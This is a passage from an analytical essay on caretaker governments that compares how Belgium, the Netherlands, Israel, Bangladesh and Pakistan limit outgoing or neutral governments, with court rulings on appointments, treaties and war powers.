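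The drawbacks were mostly delays. Brans and colleagues list delays to digital government projects, a fund for victims of medical errors, the reorganisation of the emergency services and a system to detect tax fraud in restaurants. Some agencies had interim managers who lacked the authority to use their powers fully. Ministers' personal staffs shrank to between 50 and 80% of their usual size. By November 2011 Belgium was paying up to 3.66 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years, although the wider debt crisis and Belgium's troubled banks also contributed.

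Most of the caretakers' changes adjusted existing policies. New goals on pensions, nuclear power and the structure of the state had to wait for the next government. In May 2013 Belgium narrowly escaped an EU fine for doing too little about its public finances. The responsible commissioner accepted that Belgium had been unable to take the necessary measures under a caretaker government.

Brans and colleagues are positive on balance and recommend flexible rules. Everyone they interviewed thought the circulars' major strength had been their brevity. But they interviewed only seven people, mostly officials and political insiders, who had good reason to like rules that left them room for judgment.

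Belgium has had more long deadlocks since. It spent 1,485 days under caretaker federal governments between 2007 and 2020, including those 541 days. Prime Minister Alexander De Croo offered his resignation the day after the June 2024 election (The Brussels Times, *Belgium now has a government 'in current affairs'*), and Bart De Wever took office on 3 February 2025, 239 days after the vote. A year later, Chini's *Belgium in Brief* described difficult savings and reforms under De Wever and near-monthly strikes against them. The Brussels region voted on the same day as the rest of the country but waited well over a year before Boris Dilliès became its minister-president (Belga News Agency).

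### The Dutch list of controversial subjects

Belgian caretakers have to show that a decision falls within current affairs. In the Netherlands, the House of Representatives instead declares certain subjects "controversial" and does not deal with them until a new cabinet takes office or the House changes its mind. The outgoing cabinet is expected not to act on them, but it can carry on with other pending business.

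Dick Schoof's cabinet resigned on 3 June 2025 after Geert Wilders's party, the PVV, left the coalition in a dispute over asylum policy. The next election was on 29 October. The House of Representatives' *Government resigns, House to set its own agenda* (2025) describes how the House decides which business to set aside after a resignation. Each standing committee proposes bills, ministers' letters and policy papers, and the full House votes on the list. Committees and parties can later propose to add or remove a subject.

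On 25 June the House voted on disputed items separately. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Verdere behandeling van aanhangige stukken* (2025) shows that parties as far apart as the PVV and the Party for the Animals voted together to add a minister's letter. On 3 July the House rejected a further change proposed by its justice committee and adopted a revised list, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Verdere behandeling van aanhangige stukken* (2025).

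That list, Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van controversiële onderwerpen zoals vastgesteld door de Kamer* (2025), contains 5 bills and 41 letters. The bills would:

- let the Senate amend bills, which requires a change to the constitution
- tighten the rules for sharing out leftover seats after elections
- change how the state controls ProRail, which manages the railway network
- set new standards for Schiphol airport and a new way to enforce them
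- link what people pay for local social support to their means

Fifteen of the 41 letters come under agriculture, and most of these concern animal welfare. Another seven are about cannabis policy, mainly an experiment with legal supply to coffee shops. Eleven of the list's 18 policy headings are empty, including defence, finance, housing and asylum.

So the House left itself free to legislate on asylum, the subject that had brought down the cabinet. *Lobbymemo 4 juli 2025* (2025), a newsletter from the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), covers the House's work that week on an emergency asylum bill, a bill to create two classes of refugee status and a large housing bill. The House passed both asylum bills on 3 July, the same day it adopted the list.

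In practice, a matter is "controversial" when a majority prefers to wait. A majority can let a bitterly disputed bill go ahead and set aside a minor letter about calf transport. Australia's guidance, by contrast, treats a dispute between the parties as a reason for ministers to hold back. An Australian official would probably have seen the asylum bills as a clear case for waiting until after the election.

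In the Netherlands, elected representatives rather than the caretakers decide what can proceed. The case for this is good after an election, as in Belgium in 2011, when newly elected MPs approved the budget. It was weaker in July 2025, because voters would replace the Dutch House in less than four months. Its position was close to what Blore calls impaired legitimacy.

The list is public and specific, so anyone can check whether a bill is on it without interpreting words like "major". The House can also revise it as circumstances change. But it covers only papers already before the House, so a minister's new idea is not covered until someone proposes adding it.

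Schoof's ministers stayed on after the October election while the parties negotiated. By June 2026, Rob Jetten was prime minister and debating cuts to social security with the House, while trade unions threatened action, according to VNG's *Lobbymemo 5 juni 2026* (2026).

### Why limits loosen

Long caretaker periods already changed how governments behaved well before 2010. Boston and colleagues describe Swedish caretakers, who usually serve two or three weeks, as keeping to administration and avoiding new bills. They cite the scholar T. Larsson's suggestion that a Swedish caretaker in office for months would operate "more and more like an ordinary cabinet". Boston and colleagues thought this prediction described the Netherlands, where forming a government can take six months or longer. Dutch caretakers drafted laws, introduced budgets, handed out subsidies and made appointments, but they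 made important political decisions only after detailed talks between the parties.

Over a shorter period, restraint can have a visible effect. France's outgoing government issued 340 decrees between 16 July and 21 September 2024, half as many as in the same weeks of the previous year, according to a 2025 report to the Assemblée nationale. The count does not measure the decrees' importance.

Time alone does not always loosen the limits on a caretaker government. In late 2019, after a year of caretaker government, Belgium was still using the previous year's budget as its guide and parliament was passing no ambitious laws, according to *Without a government for a year, Belgium shows what happens to politics*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. The 2011 caretakers obtained their budget after about as long in office, but they were also under pressure from lenders and the European Commission.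 The longer a caretaker period lasts, the more likely it is that something urgent will come up, and the more urgent postponed decisions become. An agency can manage without a director for a month, but after a year it may have no one with the authority to reorganise it.

Strict limits therefore do more harm the longer they last. Loose limits cause a different problem, because if a caretaker can pass budgets and make appointments almost as usual, losing its mandate makes little practical difference. The parties may also feel less pressure to reach a deal, especially those whose ministers are still in office. Brans and colleagues argue that fear of higher borrowing costs helped push Belgium's parties into a coalition in late 2011. If so, easing the pressure on parties by loosening the limits could prolong caretaker government. But it would be harsh to keep services short of money or leadership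 just to put pressure on negotiators, and the pressure may not work where voters keep returning a divided parliament, as they did in Israel from 2019.

Loosening some limits seems better than loosening all of them. After several months, a caretaker should be able to make more decisions that a successor can easily undo, if a newly elected parliament approves each one and the measure has an end date. Long appointments and permanent commitments should stay difficult. Belgium's 2011 budget would pass this test, because the new parliament voted for it and it covered a single year. The choice of a National Bank governor would probably fail, because a governor can serve for years after the caretakers have gone and the bank could have had an acting head.

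## Israel: restraint enforced by the courts and the attorney general

Ehud Barak resigned as Israel's prime minister in December 2000 but kept negotiating a peace agreement with the Palestinian Authority. He hoped to sign it before a special election on 6 February 2001. The attorney general, Elyakim Rubinstein, told him in a memo that the agreement would pose challenges and risks unlike those of any earlier one. If Barak signed and then lost, his successor would inherit terms on the most divisive question in Israeli politics.

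Several groups of citizens asked Israel's Supreme Court to stop the talks. In *Weiss v. Prime Minister* (2001), decided twelve days before the vote, the court refused by six votes to one. But it also held, for the first time, that a caretaker government can have less discretion than an ordinary one and that courts can enforce the difference. No statute limited what caretakers could do, so the court had to base the limit on something other than legislation.

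### The argument over Barak's talks

The petitioners wanted the court to confine Barak to ongoing business, a limit that Belgium's Council of State can enforce by annulling a caretaker's acts. They based this limit on the Basic Law on the government (Israel's Basic Laws serve in place of a single constitution), constitutional custom, and governments' general duty to act reasonably. They added that Barak lacked the votes he would need in the Knesset, Israel's 120-seat parliament, to give up territory. The Knesset was also in recess, so in their view nobody was really supervising him.

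Rubinstein replied that the Basic Law keeps an outgoing government in office without reducing its powers. He accepted that Barak should be very cautious during an election, but thought the Knesset and the public should judge whether Barak had been. He also gave the court an undertaking that the text of any agreement would state that it needed the approval of the government and the Knesset.

Aharon Barak, the court's president and no relation of the prime minister, wrote the main opinion. He found nothing in the Basic Law that limited caretakers to ongoing business. A public committee had considered importing that rule from Europe but advised against it, because "ongoing business" was too vague and a limit might leave the state unable to respond to a sudden crisis. The Knesset had since passed a new Basic Law without adding such a limit. The petitioners also had not proved that Israel had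 a custom of limiting caretakers in this way.

### A narrower range of reasonable decisions

The court based its limit on the petitioners' third argument, which concerned reasonableness. Israeli judges can overturn a government decision that is extremely unreasonable. They ask whether the decision falls within a "range of reasonableness", the set of decisions that a reasonable holder of that power could make, rather than whether they would have made the same decision themselves. The width of the range depends on the power.

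The court held that the range can be narrower than usual for a caretaker. The law keeps ministers in office after a resignation so that the country is never without a government, but only until their replacements arrive. They should therefore show restraint unless there is "a vital public need to act", which they must meet. The range narrows further as the handover approaches and is narrowest after the election.

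The opinion gives two examples. Caretakers should generally leave senior appointments to the next government, unless there is a vital need to fill the post or the appointment is a professional one with no good reason to wait. But a government could obviously defend the country from "a war that broke out" in its last days.

A caretaker government in Israel has all the powers of an ordinary government, and the courts review how it uses them. This is more flexible than Belgium's three classes of permitted business but harder to predict. Justice Itzhak Zamir, who agreed with the result, called the rule innovative and wrote that time would tell where it would lead.

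In July 2023 the Knesset barred judges from reviewing the decisions of the government and its ministers for reasonableness. This would have removed the basis of the *Weiss* test, but the Supreme Court struck down the change in January 2024 by eight votes to seven.

### Why the talks continued

Foreign and defence policy gives any Israeli government a wide range of reasonable choices. Barak's negotiators saw a rare opportunity, while the petitioners saw a danger to the country's future. The majority thought weighing the two was a political task. The Knesset could question Barak or change the law if it wanted to stop him. The majority also relied on Rubinstein's undertaking. An agreement that needed the Knesset's approval would not bind a successor simply because Barak had signed it.

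The petitioners feared that even an offer would weaken the next government's position. Zamir answered that Barak could announce the same concessions in an election speech, and no court would stop him. The comparison is not quite right, because the other side is more likely to treat an offer as the starting point for the next round if it was made in negotiations.

Justice Jacob Türkel dissented. He accepted the test but thought it should become stricter as the end of a term approaches, until the government has to prove a "very vital" need. Barak's lawyers had given many reasons why the court should not restrict him, but none for negotiating in those particular twelve days. Türkel also doubted that the Knesset could act. A bill to restrict the signing of an agreement had the support of 61 members, a majority, but was still stuck in committee. He would have barred the government from making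 any agreements or understandings that might constrain its successor.

Türkel had the better argument about urgency and the Knesset. The majority's one good answer was that the undertaking limited the harm. Barak reached no agreement and lost to Ariel Sharon.

The precedent helped Ehud Olmert when he led a caretaker government in 2008. The court let him continue talks with Syria and the Palestinians and rejected an opposition member's claim that his negotiations differed from Barak's, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court*.

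### A border agreement five days before an election

On 27 October 2022, five days before an election, Yair Lapid's caretaker government completed an agreement with Lebanon on their maritime border. Shany (2023), in *International Law of the Sea Meets Israeli Constitutional Law*, explains that the two countries had submitted competing lines to the United Nations, with about 870 square kilometres of sea between them. Israel accepted Lebanon's line in return for a share of the proceeds from a gas field that might cross the old Israeli line, and it kept security control of waters near the coast. Benjamin Netanyahu, then opposition leader, accused the government of surrendering Israeli waters to an enemy.

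Two right-wing organisations, a group of private citizens and the party of far-right politician Itamar Ben Gvir petitioned the Supreme Court. They argued that the agreement gave away territory and so needed a referendum, that a caretaker government could not make such an agreement, and that custom required a Knesset vote.

The attorney general's office defended the agreement. On territory, it advised that waters more than 12 nautical miles from the coast are not part of the state, although Israel has some rights in them. Within that limit, it said, Israel and Lebanon had never settled the boundary, so Israel was not giving up anything that was clearly its own. The court accepted this. The strip at issue within the 12 miles averaged only 300 metres wide.

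The three judges unanimously rejected the petitions on 23 October and published their reasons on 13 December, six weeks after the election. Esther Hayut, the court's president, dealt with the caretaker question and accepted that signing before the election served a vital public interest that could not wait. She relied on classified reports in which the security agencies described a unique "window of opportunity". The judges had read these without the petitioners present, with the consent of both sides. Shany infers that the reports concerned the approaching end of the Lebanese president's term and threats by the armed group Hezbollah to attack an Israeli gas field if production started without a deal.

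The government deposited the agreement in the Knesset for two weeks, as it does with ordinary treaties, and a subcommittee discussed it, but the government did not ask the Knesset to vote. It defended this decision by arguing that most members could not see the classified reports. Justice Noam Sohlberg held that the decision was lawful and that earlier governments' practice did not bind this one. Shany suggests that the collapse of the governing coalition may also explain the government's reluctance to hold a vote.

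Lapid's government had a better answer than Barak's to Türkel's question of why the matter could not wait. But the agreement was meant to be permanent, and it lacked the safeguard that had reassured the court in *Weiss* in 2001, the Knesset's power to reject whatever Barak signed. In 2022 the successor's main protection was that three judges read the secret reports, and the court is generally reluctant to overrule the government on security. A government that cannot show parliament its evidence could at least show it to the opposition leader, who in this case soon became prime minister.

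### Seven questions for government lawyers

Few caretaker decisions reach the Supreme Court, so the attorney general often applies the test instead. In Israel, the attorney general's legal advice to the government binds ministers unless a court rules otherwise. Each ministry also has its own legal adviser.

Raz Nizri, then a deputy attorney general, sent these advisers instructions at the start of the 2021 campaign. The letter, Israel's Ministry of Justice's *היערכות משפטית לתקופת הבחירות לכנסת ה-24* (2020), bases restraint on the next government's freedom of action and on fair competition in the election. Nizri then suggested seven questions:

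1. How urgent is the action, and would waiting harm the public? A legal duty to act, such as a court order or a contract, generally shows that it is necessary.
2. How close is the election? The nearer it is, and the less vital the action, the more carefully lawyers should consider the other questions.
3. Would the action create facts that the next government would find hard to change?
4. Is the policy so politically sensitive that a new government might well want something else?
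5. Did professional staff begin the work before the election period, or is it a new initiative from politicians?
6. How large is the effect, for example on the government's budget priorities?
7. Does the action benefit voters in a way that could look like campaigning?

Lawyers do not need to ask these questions about routine work. Government bills also raise fewer problems because the Knesset has to pass them. When a decision does need checking, the fifth question is especially useful because lawyers can usually answer it from ministry files, and a minister would find it much harder to invent a year of staff work than to claim urgency.

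The current attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, applied the same approach in July 2026, when the Knesset dissolved ahead of an election on 27 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Attorney-General curbs outgoing government power ahead of October election* reports that she did not order a general freeze. She wrote that more urgent and essential actions require less restraint. Ministers must consult their ministry's legal adviser before any decision outside routine administration, and legal opinions on cabinet proposals must address the election-period limits.

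She also wrote that restraint can begin before the formal dissolution, once an election is clearly coming, so lawyers should review decisions from the preceding weeks too. Three days earlier one of her deputies, Gil Limon, had complained of a "flood of draft resolutions" as the Knesset's recess approached, so ministers were evidently still trying to get decisions through in time. Her approach partly solves the problem of Australia's fixed starting date, although nobody can say exactly when the restraint begins. Under such a rule, Victoria's ministers would probably have had to explain why the East West Link contract could not wait.

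Outside groups help to enforce the rules. In August the Movement for Quality Government in Israel, a campaigning organisation, wrote to officials about what it saw as attempts to rush appointments through before the election, including senior posts in the railways and the Tel Aviv metro authority (*קידום מינויים תוך ניסיון לעקוף את כללי האיפוק והריסון בתקופת בחירות*, 2026). In a second letter, *הקפאת קיבוע גופים ותפקידים זמניים במשרד הביטחון בתקופת בחירות* (2026), it asked officials to stop a minister making temporary structures in the Defence Ministry permanent. The structures had been set up for one minister, Bezalel Smotrich, and the group argued that keeping them would bind the next government. Its letters carry some weight because it has often taken governments to the Supreme Court.

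### The cost of empty posts

Under the attorney general's separate guideline on appointments, numbered 1.1501, caretakers should normally leave senior posts for the next government, but may fill one if there is a real and vital need and an empty post would damage an important public interest. Another factor is how far the selection process had gone by a date set for each election.

This worked less well when elections kept failing to produce a government. Netanyahu led a caretaker government from December 2018 to May 2020, as The Independent recounts, and Israel held four elections between April 2019 and March 2021. In September 2020, the Israel Democracy Institute's *החובה לאייש משרות בכירות בשירות הממשלתי* (2020) complained that Israel had lacked a permanent police commissioner since December 2018 and a permanent state attorney, its chief prosecutor, since December 2019. The institute warned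 of harm to the running of the government and to democratic checks and balances. These two vacancies were particularly awkward because Netanyahu was under indictment for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, and an acting police chief or prosecutor who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to upset the people who will make the appointment.

Caretaker restraint explains only some of the vacancies. Israel had a full government from May to December 2020, but its two main parties had agreed to freeze senior appointments for the first hundred days and then could not agree on rules for making them. After that government fell, ministers could cite caretaker restraint to justify leaving the posts vacant.

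In the Supreme Court's *התנועה למען איכות השלטון בישראל נ' היועץ המשפטי לממשלה* (2021), decided two days after the fourth election, Chief Justice Esther Hayut held that even a caretaker government cannot completely abandon its duty to fill public posts. Many people chosen to head embassies and other missions were waiting for cabinet approval, and some missions had only an acting head or none. The court ordered Netanyahu and his coalition partner, Benny Gantz, to complete senior appointments with proper speed, subject to the caretaker rules. The government had to examine each proposed appointment and bring forward those the public interest required. Judges elsewhere rarely order a caretaker to act, though South Korea's Constitutional Court came close when it faulted an acting president for withholding a judge's appointment.

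During the same years, caretaker governments imposed some of the most severe restrictions in Israel's history. Golan and Farber's *A War on Two Fronts* describes how two of them managed the coronavirus pandemic and argues that such far-reaching powers need effective review. A caretaker government could confine people to their homes while struggling to appoint a prosecutor. This was more reasonable than it sounds, because controlling infection could not be delayed until a coalition formed, but it shows how much the exception for vital need allows.

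### War powers after the October 2026 election

The election of 27 October 2026 gave neither political bloc a clear majority, and Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker while a new war with Iran seemed possible. Zimuky and Eichner (2026), in *Israel's caretaker government can go to war with Iran despite legal constraints*, report that his government must show restraint over appointments and avoid decisions its successor cannot reverse. It may still start a war with the approval of the full government or its security cabinet, a smaller group of ministers. Section 40 of the Basic Law requires this approval and makes no exception for caretakers. Zimuky and Eichner expected either body to approve a war unanimously.

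Critics had worried before the vote that Netanyahu might use a war to influence the election or the coalition talks afterwards, although there was no public evidence that he intended to. Eichner (2026), in *Can Netanyahu legally launch a war against Iran before elections?*, quotes Lapid as saying that caretakers must not take steps that "fundamentally change reality", but that the legal position was a question for experts. As caretaker, Lapid had himself led a military operation in Gaza and, three months later, agreed a permanent border. Oved Yehezkel, a former cabinet secretary, said the limits mainly concern appointments and budgets and leave caretakers considerable freedom in defence and foreign affairs.

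Past practice gives less support than the law does for a caretaker government starting a broad war. Caretaker governments fought in Gaza in May 2021, after Hamas fired rockets towards Jerusalem, and again in August 2022, but both operations were limited and neither resembled a broad war that Israel chose to start. *Weiss* does not settle the matter either, because its example was a war that had already broken out. A court could still ask whether there was a vital need to attack before a new government took office, but after the 2022 ruling it would probably defer to ministers who produced classified reports of an urgent threat.

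The clearest restraint so far came from the army, whose chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, reportedly blocked Netanyahu's attempts to bring forward strikes on Iran before the election. He objected to the timing, not the operation itself. Blocking them may have been wise, but a democracy should not have to depend on a general to decide when an elected government's mandate is too weak for a war.

By 16 November the new Knesset had been sworn in and the parties were still negotiating, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *What Powers Does a Caretaker Government Have?*. The institute notes that the Basic Law's only special provision on caretaker governments expands their powers by letting them replace a departing minister with another Knesset member without the Knesset's approval.

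### Whether the rule tracks irreversibility

Israel's rule restrains a caretaker government more in making appointments than in going to war, even though a new government can replace the head of the railways, with some difficulty, but cannot undo a war. The rule would therefore be backwards if its only purpose were to prevent irreversible decisions. Under the guidelines, how hard a decision would be to change is a consideration, but a vital need can outweigh it, and in security matters the courts usually let the government decide what is vital.

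There is good reason to treat appointments and military action differently, because delay has different consequences for each. A deputy can run the railways for three months, but no equivalent stopgap exists when missiles are on their way. If caretaker governments were barred from military action, Israel's enemies would also know when to attack, and the 2018 to 2020 caretaker period lasted nearly a year and a half. Judges are better placed to recognise a political favour in an appointment than to assess intelligence about Iran. Appointments are also harder to reverse than they look, as with Belgium's central bank governor.

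This reasoning justifies defending the country against an attack, and probably striking first if one is imminent. It is a much weaker justification for a war that the government could start as easily in January as in November. Waiting would then do less harm, and the risk that ministers chose the date for their own benefit is at least as great as it is with an appointment.

Israel could therefore leave caretakers free to respond to attacks but require approval from outside the government for a war of choice. The new Knesset is the obvious body to give it. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *What Can the New Knesset Do in the Meantime?*, Assaf Shapira notes that it has a fresh mandate and can legislate and supervise ministers before a new government forms. A public debate would reveal the plan, but a small committee with security clearance could examine the evidence in private, as one did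 with the maritime agreement. Its members should include the leaders of any party that might form the next government, because that government would have to finish the war.

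## Bangladesh and Pakistan: neutral caretakers appointed to run an election

Most of the caretakers described so far came from the outgoing government, and many hoped to win the next election. Bangladesh and Pakistan have instead tried a system in which the incumbents leave office before the vote, and people with no stake in the result govern under written limits until a new government is ready.

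Bangladesh first appointed a neutral caretaker in December 1990, after protests forced out its military ruler, Hussain Muhammad Ershad. The opposition parties refused to contest an election except under a neutral government, so Chief Justice Shahabuddin Ahmed became acting president and ran the election. The constitution did not provide for this, but the parliament elected in 1991 retroactively approved what his government had done, as the Supreme Court of Bangladesh recounts in *Dr. Badiul Alam Mojumder and others versus Abdul Mannan Khan and others* (2025).

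The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won that election and did not want to repeat the arrangement, but its main rival, the Awami League, wanted to make it permanent. The opposition boycotted parliament and called general strikes, and in December 1994, 147 of its members resigned their seats. A lawyer, Syed Ishtiaq Ahmed, suggested that the parties agree on about ten neutral people, let them win by-elections for the vacant seats unopposed, and make them the cabinet, so that everyone in power would technically have been elected, but the parties could not agree on this either.

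The main opposition parties boycotted the next election, in February 1996. Almost all members of the resulting parliament were from the BNP, and it lasted eleven days. It passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which met the opposition's demand, by 268 votes to none and then dissolved itself.

### The limits in Article 58D

The amendment created a "Non-Party Care-taker Government" led by a chief adviser, who had a prime minister's powers except over defence. *Care-taker Government, Election Commission and Parliamentary Election* (Ahmed, 2021) describes the limits in Article 58D. The caretakers were to carry on the government's routine functions and help the Election Commission hold a fair vote. They could make no policy decision "except in the case of necessity for the discharge of such functions". For example, if a fertiliser pricing scheme ran out, they could presumably set a new price to keep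 supplies reaching farmers, but they could not redesign farm subsidies.

On paper, Article 58D was stricter than New Zealand's rule, under which ministers can make almost any urgent decision if they establish that a parliamentary majority supports it. A chief adviser had no parliament to ask for that support. But Article 58D did not specify who should judge whether a policy decision was necessary, so in practice the caretakers judged it themselves.

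The written limits also help answer the main objection to the design, that nobody elected the caretakers. Imran Siddiq, a lawyer in the 2025 case, argued that Article 58D preserved representative democracy because it left policy to the elected parliament. His argument is good as long as the caretakers obey the article.

Bangladesh's caretaker governments ran the elections of June 1996, 2001 and 2008. Each time, the party that had last governed lost, and observers broadly accepted the result. The Awami League then won the 2014, 2018 and 2024 elections while in government, and its opponents either boycotted them or called them rigged. Six elections are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that neutral caretakers made a difference.

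### How 90 days became two years

The amendment offered the post of chief adviser first to the most recently retired chief justice, which was meant to keep politicians out of the choice. But in 2004 the BNP government raised the judges' retirement age by two years, which put K. M. Hasan next in line. The Awami League considered him a BNP sympathiser.

Hasan declined the post of chief adviser in October 2006 amid violent protests. President Iajuddin Ahmed, whom the BNP had put in office, then took the post himself, and the Awami League announced a boycott. On 11 January 2007, eleven days before the planned vote, the president declared a state of emergency with the army's backing and resigned as chief adviser. Fakhruddin Ahmed, a former head of the central bank, replaced him and stayed until January 2009.

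The constitution set a 90-day deadline for the election, but the caretaker government remained in office until a new prime minister took over, so missing the deadline prolonged its term. This differs from *Abdul Mannan Khan vs. Government of Bangladesh & others*, a summary of a later court case, which describes the system as designed for 90 days. The 1996 amendment also let the president declare an emergency during a caretaker period without a prime minister's signature.

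Fakhruddin's government had a serious reason for some of the delay. The electoral roll contained millions of false or duplicate names, and officials built a new one with voters' photographs. This arguably fell within the caretaker government's task, since its purpose was to hold a fair election. Its anti-corruption drive, during which it jailed the leaders of both main parties, Sheikh Hasina of the Awami League and Khaleda Zia of the BNP, is much harder to justify on those grounds. The caretakers had no party of their own to favour, but they and the officers behind them clearly had views about who should lead the existing parties.

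### Abolition and an uprising

In May 2011 the Supreme Court struck down the Thirteenth Amendment by four votes to three. The majority objected to rule by unelected people and feared that the prospect of becoming chief adviser might influence judges. The retirement-age dispute had already shown that governments had a reason to interfere with the judiciary.

Even so, the Supreme Court of Bangladesh said in its short order that the next two elections could go ahead under the system, and that parliament could remove judges from it in the meantime. Parliament, now controlled by the Awami League, instead abolished the system within two months, before the judges had published their full reasons. The full reasons, published in September 2012, omitted the permission for two more elections.

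The Awami League demanded neutral caretakers while in opposition, then abolished the system after taking office. The BNP resisted the system, then enacted it, and later went to court to get it back. Each party mostly wanted neutral caretakers when the other was in power, which suggests that both expected the system to weaken an incumbent.

A student-led uprising forced Sheikh Hasina from office in August 2024. The constitution no longer provided for a caretaker, but an interim government took over under Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel peace laureate. It set out to reform the state, prosecute those responsible for killing protesters, and hold an election. Article 58D would have ruled out most of the reform. Yunus's supporters said his government's authority came from the uprising and from broad agreement among the parties.

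His government sought a mandate for its reforms from the parties and the voters. *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh's Constitution* (Hossain, 2026) reports that the government negotiated with the parties and that most of them adopted the July National Charter in October 2025. The president then issued an order on how to carry out the constitutional changes. On 12 February 2026, nearly 69% of voters backed reform in a referendum held alongside the parliamentary election.

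### The ruling of November 2025

Three months before that election, seven Supreme Court judges unanimously set aside the 2011 judgment and restored the caretaker system. They also held that it could not operate until the next parliament had been elected and dissolved. Chief Justice Syed Refaat Ahmed pointed out that the restored text requires the appointment of a chief adviser to begin within fifteen days of a dissolution. The last parliament had dissolved in August 2024, so the deadline had passed.

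Khan (2025), in *Judicial Authority and Democratic Legitimacy*, finds it puzzling that the court revived the system but exempted the upcoming election. The fifteen-day rule is a reasonable explanation. The exemption was also convenient, because applying Article 58D to Yunus's government would have cast doubt on its power to pursue reforms. The chief justice wrote that he wanted to keep the transition stable.

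He also blamed the 2011 majority for "a dystopian descent into authoritarian practice". This is somewhat unfair, because the short order would have allowed two more elections under neutral caretakers, and parliament chose to end the system at once.

Parliament had separately abolished the system by amendment. The High Court found that amendment partly unconstitutional in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on 9 July 2026, as ConstitutionNet reports in *In Bangladesh, supreme court restores caretaker government system and referendum provision* (2026).

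After the BNP won the February election, a dispute arose over Yunus's reform procedure. The president's order required new members of parliament to sit also as a Constitutional Reform Council. BNP members took only their parliamentary oath, while members of the alliance led by Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party, also took the council oath, according to *Vice-president post proposed to form caretaker government, Salahuddin says* (2026). The BNP wants to amend the constitution through parliament in the usual way, but the opposition insists on the council, which it says the referendum requires.

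The opposition's argument is strong because voters endorsed reform directly. But an unelected government had designed the procedure and let voters answer only yes or no. Yunus's government could put reform on the agenda, but after leaving office it could not make an elected majority follow that procedure.

### Pakistan's 442 personnel decisions

Pakistan's constitution requires the outgoing prime minister and the leader of the opposition to try to agree on a caretaker prime minister. If they fail, a parliamentary committee tries, and if it also fails, the Election Commission decides. In March 2013 both attempts failed, and the commission chose a retired judge, Mir Hazar Khan Khoso.

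Khoso's government held office for about ten weeks. According to the Supreme Court of Pakistan in *Khawaja Muhammad Asif versus Federation of Pakistan & others*, the government by its own count made 442 appointments, promotions, transfers and similar decisions, and classed only 114 of them as routine transfers. It replaced the heads of the National Highway Authority and the electricity regulator on 16 May, five days after the election. Its law minister, Ahmar Bilal Soofi, wrote to warn his colleagues against exceeding their mandate.

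The caretakers had a partial excuse. In April the Election Commission had told them to transfer the top civil servants in every ministry unless they saw no need, and to replace police chiefs and heads of public bodies who were not independent, so that officials could not influence the vote. A neutral caretaker may therefore have to disturb the administration to make an election fair, even though it also has a duty to leave things as they are. The court let stand transfers and appointments of senior government officers during the election process, but it found that the commission's instruction had not authorised the caretakers to fill vacancies or grant promotions.

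The petitioner, Khawaja Asif, was a politician whose party had just won the election. The court ruled in June 2013 that caretakers may handle only day-to-day affairs and threats to the nation such as war, disaster and terrorism. It raised the usual concerns about mandate and accountability, and also warned that caretakers with full powers might try to stay in office longer.

To support these limits, the judges quoted official guidance from Australia, Canada and Britain, so PM&C's non-binding advice on appointments helped support a binding judgment in Pakistan. The court noted that Australian ministers who flout the conventions risk losing votes. Legal limits matter more for neutral caretakers, because they are not standing for election and voters cannot punish them.

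The court declared most of the caretakers' personnel orders void but allowed the new government to keep any it considered in the public interest. This protected the new government's freedom of action well, since ministers could keep good appointees without having to accept the rest. It also gave Asif's party a say over hundreds of jobs. The court recognized the danger of patronage and called for an independent commission to oversee senior appointments under elected governments too.

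### Section 230 and the 2023 exception

Parliament put detailed limits into section 230 of the Elections Act 2017. A caretaker government must attend to day-to-day matters, help the Election Commission and be impartial. It must also keep to activities that are routine, non-controversial, urgent, in the public interest and reversible by the next government. In addition, it may not:

- make major policy decisions, except on urgent matters
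- make decisions that pre-empt the next government's authority
- promote officials or make major appointments, though it may make acting or short-term ones
- transfer officials without the Election Commission's approval
- sign binding international agreements, except in an exceptional case

The items in Pakistan's list are joined by "and", unlike those in Canada's similar list, so a caretaker's activity should meet every one. Read literally, this requirement is very strict, because much routine work is not urgent. It would also rule out an urgent but irreversible step, although the ban on major policy decisions makes an exception for urgency.

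An official told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that under these rules the caretaker finance minister in 2018, Shamshad Akhtar, could attend an International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting but could not sign an agreement with the IMF. Dawn also reported that the caretakers had left oil prices for the elected government to decide. The paper contrasted them with Moeen Qureshi, a former World Bank official who used three months as caretaker prime minister in 1993 to devalue the currency and push through economic reforms.

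The ban on signing became a practical problem in 2023. Shehbaz Sharif's government agreed a nine-month loan of $3 billion with the IMF that summer, shortly before it was due to make way for caretakers. The IMF would pay in stages, checking before each payment that Pakistan was meeting the conditions, so the caretakers would need to be able to deal with the IMF.

The first draft of an amendment went much further than this required, and would have let caretakers make decisions for the "economic interests of Pakistan", according to Dawn's *Draft law to empower caretaker set-up*. Almost any policy could fit that description. After objections, the government narrowed the text, and parliament passed it on 26 July over complaints that it was unconstitutional, as Shehzad (2023) reports in *Interim set-up empowered to take care of economy*. The limits in section 230 no longer apply when caretakers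 act on existing agreements with other countries or international bodies, or on certain projects already begun, including privatisations. The government said it wanted to protect decisions the cabinet had already made, according to The Standard.

The exception resembles Belgium's rule on business already under way, but it does not require ministers to have already made the policy choices. If an earlier government had started selling a state company, caretakers could therefore settle the price and terms, and a successor would struggle to undo them. The exception also suspends all of the section's first two parts, including the duty to be impartial. A narrower amendment could have let caretakers meet conditions Pakistan had already accepted while leaving the other limits in place.

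The caretakers who took office that August, under Anwaar-ul-Haq Kakar, also stayed longer than planned. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the Election Commission said it needed time to redraw constituencies after a census, and Pakistan voted in February 2024. In two provinces, caretakers governed for more than a year. As in Bangladesh, the election deadline did little to limit the caretakers' term, because they stayed until someone could replace them. A fixed term, like those American law sets for acting officials, would be a stricter limit, but if it expired before an election, the country would need another government.

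### Who chooses the neutral people

Pakistan relies on political rivals to agree on a caretaker, which works only if the two sides actually oppose each other. By 2023 most members of Imran Khan's party, the main opposition, had left the National Assembly, and the official leader of the opposition had broken with Khan. The Wire's *Pakistan Has Just Given More Powers to Its Caretaker Government* concluded that the ruling parties would in effect make the choice themselves. Some in the government suggested the serving finance minister, Ishaq Dar, as caretaker prime minister, but a coalition partner rejected him.

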